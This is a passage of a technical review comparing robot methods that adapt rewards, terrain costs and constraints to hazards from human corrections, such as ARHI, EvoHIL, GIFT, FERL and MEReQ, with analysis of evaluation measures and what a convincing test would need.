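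The tests used WayFAST, a set of outdoor robot images for which people made 19,872 comparisons for training and 4,965 for testing. The measure is the share of test comparisons on which the estimator disagrees with people. The measure counts two points as equal if their scores differ by less than a threshold.

CHUNGUS, a competing method from *Do You Know the Way?* (Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell, 2025), is designed for use during a drive. When a camera image is unlike its labeled images, the robot stops and asks a person to compare a few pairs of points. It then retrains a small network on frozen embeddings within a couple of seconds. W-RIZZ, another competing method, trains a whole vision network on such comparisons.

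| Estimator | Comparisons of images used | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the word "tarmac" | None | 23.9% | 34.4% | 35% |
| Language rules only | None | 27.0% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| CHUNGUS | From another dataset | 19.9% | 16% | 27.4% |
| Language rules, then images | From another dataset | 30.9% | 19.9% | 24.1% |
| Weighted sum of the embedding | All of WayFAST | 24.6% | 16.4% | 23.7% |
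| W-RIZZ | All of WayFAST | 16.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Language rules, then images | All of WayFAST | 17.1% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

People called the two points equal in 65% of the test comparisons, so an estimator that called every pair equal would disagree with them 35% of the time. The language rules alone predict these judgments poorly, since even at the highest threshold their disagreement rate is less than three percentage points lower. Using more rules did not help, as 27,281 comparisons between descriptions gave worse results than 307.

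With all the image comparisons, the method roughly matches W-RIZZ while training about 8,200 parameters. Its main advantage appears when labels are scarce. Schwaiger and colleagues trained it on subsets as small as two images, which supply three comparisons, and repeated each test five times. At the two higher thresholds, starting from the language rules clearly reduced disagreement when there were few images. This matters for a person correcting a robot in the field, who might give ten comparisons but not 20,000. The weighted sum did worse than the prototypes, which suggests that a single weight per number in the embedding is too crude for setting terrain costs.

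The study supports the claim that a few comparisons can adjust terrain costs to a new place. However, it did not use these estimates to drive a robot, and its results do not separate hazards from ground that is merely slow, so it does not test whether such comparisons can keep a robot out of danger.

### Small updates to a pretrained task reward

A robot arm's reward often has to measure progress on a task. A pretrained vision-language model can estimate this from camera images, but its general estimates may not suit a particular arm or how it moves. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) presents ARHI, a method that corrects the estimates while the robot trains in the real world. ARHI freezes the large model and makes lightweight updates on top of it, so a few interventions cannot erase what the model already learned. Two processes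 run in parallel to turn occasional human interventions into frequent training signals for both the reward and the policy.

On six real manipulation tasks, ARHI reduced human effort by 28.0% compared with strong baselines and cut the performance loss under changed conditions by 47.6%. For example, if a competing method's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, a loss 47.6% smaller would leave the robot at 69%. These figures measure task performance and human effort, not harm avoided.

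*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates a simpler reward, a network that predicts from camera images whether the task is complete. If the network wrongly predicts success and is then trained on that prediction, it will become more confident in the error. EvoHIL therefore counts a frame as a success only if a person explicitly confirms it. Every other frame provisionally counts as a failure, even if the network predicted success. A revised network must score above 0.92 on held-out examples, and the reward in use then moves only a tenth of the way towards it.

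In one candy-pushing task, the scene changed twice during training. By the end, the updated network agreed with people's confirmations about 96% of the time, while the original network's agreement had fallen to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The 96% figure is probably too high, because the test frames came from the same stored data as the training frames. Success rates are stronger evidence. Under a fixed change of lighting, the full system pushed the candy correctly in 93% of trials, compared with 70% without the reward updates.

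The experiments tested a change in lighting. This reward could hardly represent a hazard, because it is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An arm that brushes against a hot stove on the way to the goal gets the same reward as one that takes an equally quick safe route, and the person confirms success at the end in both cases.

### Carrying a reward to unseen objects

A correction about a laptop should also protect a tablet. FLEX broadens the feature to achieve this, whereas *GIFT*, published in March 2026, leaves the features and the reward alone and relabels the new objects. A language model first compares the person's demonstrations with the paths of an ordinary planner in the same scenes. From the differences it infers an intent, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When unseen objects appear, the model uses the intent to match each one to an object from training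 or to mark it as irrelevant. If f is this matching, the reward of a new path ξ′ is

$$\tilde R(\xi') = R\big(f(\xi')\big)$$

If the weight for passing over a laptop is −3, the robot would also subtract 3 for passing over a tablet and nothing for passing over a fruit bowl.

The researchers tested how well GIFT predicted which of two paths a person would prefer, using four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They compared it with matching by appearance, matching by name, and a language model that did not receive the intent. In packing art supplies, matching by name mistook a toothbrush for a paintbrush, and matching by appearance mistook a broomstick for one. Both missed modelling clay, which GIFT matched correctly. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% in carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill.

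Only the mug task, in which the robot had to keep liquids away from things that water would damage, closely resembles avoiding a hazard. Sweeping paper away from a spill is a milder case. The trials on a real Franka arm involved art supplies and valuables, so they tested new objects and preferences but not hazards.

GIFT also cannot represent a new kind of danger. If the demonstrations concerned only liquids and electronics, a hot stove is irrelevant to the inferred intent and gets no penalty. The cautious planner in inverse reward design would have planned for the worst case. GIFT does not yet estimate its confidence or abstain when a match is doubtful. It has a proven bound on the error that matching can introduce, but this error is measured against the learned reward applied directly to the new scene. That reward may be arbitrary for an unseen object, so staying close to it is little evidence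 of safety.

### When a hazard resembles something safe

Each of these systems tends to score a new thing like whatever it resembles. This lets one click cover every tree, but it can also lead the system to score a hazard as safe. When Sivaprakasam and colleagues ran SALON on data from a wheelchair, it first gave rough cobblestones the same score as smooth pavement, and corrected the error within five seconds of driving over them. A wheelchair can survive driving over cobblestones, but a vehicle that mistakes thin ice on a pond for a firm track may not survive long enough to correct its error.

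A person's correction may not fix such an error. In the prototype example, suppose an icy stretch of road has similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the road, grass and wall prototypes.

| Patch | Weight on road | Weight on grass | Weight on wall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.89 |
| Icy road | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.83 |

The operator compares the two patches and says that the icy one is worse, so training tries to separate their scores by 0.5. Changing only the prototypes' values could separate the scores by at most 0.12, with road set to 1 and both grass and wall set to 0. The robot would then refuse to cross grass and would still drive onto the ice. The full method can also move a prototype towards the icy patch's embedding, which solves the problem if the two patches' embeddings differ enough. If the frozen model gives both patches the same embedding, no number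 of comparisons will separate their scores.

Checks for unfamiliar scenes do not catch this error, because the hazard looks familiar. SALON's rule of treating distant embeddings as lethal would not apply to ice that resembles road. CHUNGUS uses a summary of the whole image to decide whether to ask for help, and a small hazard in a familiar field may hardly change that summary. PATH's cautious setting helps only where its proposed cost maps differ, and they may all assign the ice the same cost as road.

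Recognising the terrain correctly is not enough either. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) points out that a class such as "grass" does not reliably indicate safe passage, which depends on the robot and on the shape of the ground. Schwaiger and colleagues matched each learned prototype to its closest description and found that walls and buildings had low scores, as they should, but "ditch" had a high one. The descriptions are rough, and one prototype changed from "sky" to "motorcycle" during training, so this does not prove that a robot would drive into ditches, but it does show that a person should check the scores before relying on them.

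An operator who knows that one stretch of road is icy may do better to mark it on a map, as the Husky's operators did with their danger zones. The mark works even if the ice looks like dry road, but it doesn't protect the robot at the next icy stretch.

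## How the cases differ and how well each was tested

A robot whose camera cannot distinguish ice from dry road needs a different repair from a robot that detects the ice but whose reward function has no penalty for it. The table compares the main method from each of the eight cases.

| Case | Reward or constraint | Who identifies the hazard | What the person does | Update | Time | Measures reported |
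|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and danger zones | Weighted sum of ground maps | People who draw it on the map | Takes over and drives a stretch | Maximum-entropy training on all examples | Up to 30 seconds | Distance from a human path |
| Arm push | Weighted sum of known features | The person pushing | Pushes the arm | Difference in feature counts between two paths | During the push | Effort, path error, regret, ratings |
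| FERL | Weighted sum plus a learned feature | The person, after a push no feature explains | Guides the arm away from the danger several times | Network training, then a weight from the push | About ten traces, then training | Error against the ground-truth reward, path scores |
| MEReQ | Old policy plus a residual reward | The supervisor, within a list of features | Takes over, then lets go | Difference in feature counts, then residual Q-learning | Rounds of simulated training | Expert steps until interventions are rare |
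| Inverse reward design | Range of possible weights | Nobody | Writes the original reward | Inference from that reward, then worst-case planning | Before any correction | Runs that entered lava |
| Correction timing | Network that values states | The supervisor | Grabs the arm | Training on pairs of states or paths | Offline | Goal inference, forecasts of corrections |
| Spoken warning | Forbidden area | The speaker | Says what to avoid | Detection, then new safety values | About 3 seconds | Violations, accuracy of the area, distance from the goal |
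| Terrain prototypes | Scores in a pretrained embedding | Written rules, then people | Says which of two points is easier to cross | Training on comparisons | Offline | Agreement with people's comparisons |

The fastest updates need the most preparation. The arm can learn during a push because its designers have already chosen the features, and updating from a spoken warning takes seconds because the detector has already learned to match words to images. FERL needs less preparation, but the person has to guide the arm about ten times.

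### Which method suits which failure

If the robot measures the right feature but weights it wrongly, the quickest fix is to push the robot if it is an arm, or to take over with a joystick if it is a vehicle. MEReQ suits a robot whose old reward nobody can read, provided its simulator contains the hazard. Comparisons between patches of ground can adjust terrain scores if the embedding separates the hazard from safe ground.

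FERL and the spoken warning both address a feature missing from the reward. FERL adds the feature, so the robot can weigh the hazard against other aims, while the spoken warning forbids an area outright. Inverse reward design protects the robot until someone teaches it the feature, but also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless.

None of the eight methods repairs a perception system that fails to detect the hazard. A person can work around the failure by drawing the hazard on the Husky's map. A spoken warning helps if the mapping software treats a rug as free floor but the camera can still find the rug by name. The timing of corrections could help a robot interpret them, but it does not repair any of the three failures.

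A robot cannot tell from a push alone which failure caused it, so it could combine these methods. It could first check whether a known feature explains the push and, if so, change that feature's weight. If not, it could ask the person to name the hazard, and if the detector found nothing under that name, ask them to mark it on a map. The studies tested these steps separately, not in sequence.

### What each measure can and cannot show

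In the original coffee example, the true weights are −1 for path length and −3 for crossing the laptop, and the best path is the detour of length 4. The table compares three robots, the last of which has the right weights but a poor planner.

| Learned laptop weight | Path taken | Error in the weight | Regret | Crosses the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Direct, length 3 | 2.1 | 2 | Yes |
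| −30 | Detour, length 4 | 27 | 0 | No |
| −3 | Long detour, length 6 | 0 | 2 | No |

The robot with a weight of −30 has by far the largest error against the ground-truth reward, yet it takes the best path. Its error would matter in a room where the only detour had a length of 20, because the robot would take it even though the person would rather it went straight across. Regret does not distinguish the robot that carries coffee over the laptop from the one that wastes two steps, so a test involving hazards should report violations separately.

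Reward error and regret can be calculated only when the true reward is known, so Chen and colleagues and Wang and Fitzgerald used intervention rates and goal inference for real people instead. The arm-push and FERL studies fixed the reward and told participants what to correct or teach, so participants didn't have to discover anything themselves.

Similarity to a human path is insensitive to small danger zones, and the formula that Wigness and colleagues used for it also does not penalize a robot for stopping early. The formula averages only over points on the robot's path, so a robot that follows the human path for ten metres and then stops would get a perfect score of zero.

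The intervention rate may fall because the robot is safer or because its supervisor is less attentive. Suppose a robot gets into danger ten times in a week and its supervisor catches nine of them. A month later, the supervisor has come to trust the robot and catches five out of ten. Interventions have fallen by 44%, but the robot gets into danger just as often. Researchers could detect this by staging a few dangers. If the supervisor catches only half of those, five interventions in a week suggest about ten real dangers. The rate can also fall because the robot gets stuck less often, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls.

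How researchers measure interventions also matters. MEReQ uses the share of time under human control, so a brief intervention has little effect on the result. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) counts interventions on a 1.6-kilometre course. The safety driver steers past the problem before handing back control, so that one difficult patch does not count several times. Counting suits hazards better, but the driver then drives part of the course, so the same count can mean different rates. Four interventions in 1.5 kilometres of autonomous driving are 2.7 per kilometre, while four in 1 kilometre are 4 per kilometre.

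Constraint violations are the most direct evidence about a hazard, but estimating how often they happen takes many runs. Thirty runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of almost 10%. A single clean run, like the one Santos and colleagues report for their real robot, is compatible with almost any rate. Violation counts also leave out near misses, which researchers could capture by recording the robot's smallest distance from the hazard.

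Santos and colleagues measured the size of the forbidden area relative to the true one, as well as an overlap score called intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a rug covers 4 square metres and the robot marks 4 square metres of which only half are rug, the size ratio is 1, but the overlap score is 2/6, or 0.33. In their hallway tests, the size ratio was close to 1 while the overlap score was fairly low. When the two areas are equal in size, the robot wrongly forbids an area of safe floor equal to the area of rug it misses. Santos and colleagues attribute the low scores to ignoring the distant parts of a detection, which accounts for the missed rug but not for the wrongly forbidden floor.

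User ratings measure how a robot feels to work with, which matters because people who find corrections tiring may stop giving them. They are weak evidence of safety, since people cannot rate a robot lower for a danger they did not notice. Ratings can also fail to reflect real improvements, such as the lower regret of the arm that gave less weight to pushes it could not explain.

### Why feedback from one environment is not enough

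A good measure can mislead if the robot is tested in the same room where it was corrected. In July 2026, Larian, Lin and colleagues proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited, error-free feedback from one environment can leave the reward undetermined.

Their proof uses ΔΦ, the difference in feature counts between two paths. Feedback reveals only which path the person prefers, and that depends on the sign of θ\*·ΔΦ, where θ\* holds the true weights. Suppose a second environment allows a difference that no combination of differences from the first can produce. There is then a direction u, at right angles to every difference in the first environment, along which the weights can change without affecting any preference there:

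$$(\theta^* + \varepsilon u)\cdot\Delta\Phi = \theta^*\cdot\Delta\Phi$$

In the second environment, at least one difference ΔΦ′ is not at right angles to u. With the sign of u chosen suitably, the preference between those two paths reverses once

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\theta^*\cdot\Delta\Phi'}{\lvert u\cdot\Delta\Phi'\rvert}$$

In a kitchen without a laptop, paths differ only in length, so u is the laptop weight. In a kitchen with one, the detour is one step longer than the direct path but avoids one laptop crossing, so its reward is higher by −1 + 3 = 2. If the laptop weight rises by more than 2, from −3 to above −1, the robot takes the direct path over the laptop.

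The theorem also covers hazards that are present. If a lamp stands so close to the laptop that every path crosses both or neither, a weight of −3 on the lamp and 0 on the laptop gives every path the same score as the reverse. Pushes then can't reveal which object the person cares about, however many there are. Moving the lamp to the other end of the table could make one push enough to tell.

Larian and colleagues also compared kinds of feedback on a small grid with two features, measuring how much of the range of possible weights remained after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed the range fastest, because each one compares the chosen action with the alternatives at every state along the path. With corrections and emergency stops, the narrowing levelled off early, and a wide range remained after 20 pieces. A correction compares two paths from the same starting state, and a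 stop compares halting with the rest of a single path, so repeated feedback often gives the same information.

Their teaching method first chooses the environments that add the most new information about the reward, then chooses feedback within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated maps, one with lava, and held out ten maps from each. Regret on the held-out maps was zero in one set and close to zero in the other. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left higher regret, even though it came from slightly more maps on average, so the choice of environments matters as well as the number. Emergency stops were the weakest form of feedback. In one set of 50 lava maps, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three forms left none.

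The teacher in these experiments was a program that had the true reward and never made mistakes, and the robot already had features for lava. The results therefore do not show that people could teach a robot about an unexpected hazard this way. A cook is unlikely to rearrange the kitchen several times after one push, though researchers designing a test could.

### What a test of adaptation would need

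A convincing test would use a hazard that is absent from the training data and for which the designers have prepared no feature. Participants would supervise an ordinary task without being told about the hazard, so the test would also measure whether and when they noticed it. Harmless substitutes, such as a dummy laptop and a cup of water, would make the test safe. Some runs should include an unfamiliar but harmless object to show whether people and robots overreact.

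After the correction, the researchers would move the hazard to several new places and change the objects beside it, for the reason Larian and colleagues give. They would then repeat the old tasks and compare the results with those from before the correction. Finally, they would remove the hazard and check that the robot went back to its efficient path, because a robot that kept avoiding hazards after they were gone might eventually have no route left.

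The table marks how far the published tests of each case meet these conditions.

| Case | Absent from training | People discover it | New places | Old behaviour kept | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and danger zones | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Arm push | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| FERL | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| MEReQ | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
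| Inverse reward design | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Correction timing | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Spoken warning | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Terrain prototypes | No | No | Partly | No | No |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. The arm-push study gets "partly" for absence because the robot already had the feature, but with a weight the researchers had set wrong. MEReQ's old reward lacked the new term completely, but most of the tasks in that study concerned preferences. In Wang and Fitzgerald's data, people decided when to grab the arm, but they were reacting to badly aimed blocks, not hazards.

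The best evidence that the Husky's learning carries over to new places concerns terrain. Road-edge weights learned at a paved junction in a wooded area also worked in a mock village with gravel and dirt roads. About two months after the training drives, the robot returned to the first site for a longer route, where its path averaged 3.04 metres from the human path, compared with 4.11 metres for the baseline. The danger-zone trials covered several routes but only one village.

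MEReQ has the clearest evidence that a robot kept its old behaviour. In simulated bottle pushing, Chen and colleagues compared the distribution of each feature under each learned policy with its distribution under the expert's policy. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Three of the four features came from the old reward. For one of these, the arm's acceleration, the divergence was 0.460 with MEReQ and 0.707 with the imitation method HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger may not have lost any of the old behaviour, though, because it started from a clone of the old policy, and that clone may already have been less smooth.

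No case tested removing a hazard, though some methods should handle it without further learning. A penalty for being close to a laptop disappears when the laptop is taken away, but a penalty on a patch of table stays, as do the areas that a spoken warning forbids. Removing the hazard would therefore also test whether the robot had learned about an object or a place.

### Retraining when the workspace changes

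Most of these methods respond only after a person objects, but the robot arm in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning...* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026) first tests each movement in a digital twin, a simulation that cameras keep matched to the real workspace. The simulated arm runs the task one or two seconds ahead of the real one. If it collides or misses the goal, an operator demonstrates the task in virtual reality and training resumes in the twin. The real arm moves only after the simulated one has succeeded safely.

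The reward function stays fixed, so the system updates the policy, not the robot's estimate of what people want. Each step within 10 centimetres of an obstacle carries a penalty equal to the reward for moving 2 centimetres towards the goal. The twin automatically applies this function to the operator's movements.

Poor demonstrations can hold a learner back, so Sun and colleagues train one network by trial and error and a separate one to copy the operator. When estimating the value of the next state, the learner gives 80% of the weight to whichever network it rates higher and 20% to the other. The table compares this method with training without demonstrations and with a common alternative in which the main policy imitates the operator directly. Each figure is the average success rate of six retrained policies.

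| Change in the workspace | No demonstrations | Direct imitation | Separate imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger obstacle | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Added pillar | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Tall box | 17% | 100% | 17% |
| Moved goal | 67% | 33% | 67% |

A person gave the demonstrations for the larger obstacle, and a program generated them for the other changes. With the larger obstacle, the separate imitator did no better than training without demonstrations, but the robot's fingers touched something in 124 of 3,000 training episodes, compared with 422 without demonstrations. The ranking of the two imitation methods reversed with the tall box, so neither is the better choice in every case.

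Each retraining run took about two hours. The operator needed 230 attempts over 35 minutes to record ten usable demonstrations that reached the goal. Demonstrations that stopped short of the goal took 77 attempts over 10 minutes. With these, the separate imitator still reached 100%, compared with 17% for direct imitation. These figures for effort come from one person in one session.

The study directly tests new places, at least for a policy. Before further retraining, the original policy and six policies retrained for the larger obstacle all scored 0 out of 100 in each of the other three scenes. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the retrained policies could still handle the original small obstacle.

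The twin can respond only to changes that appear in the robot's observations, such as the size of an obstacle, and that cause a failure under the existing reward. If a laptop lay flat on the table and the arm would not hit it, a path that carried an open cup of coffee over the laptop would pass the preview. Retraining would start only after someone gave the robot a reason to count that path as a failure.
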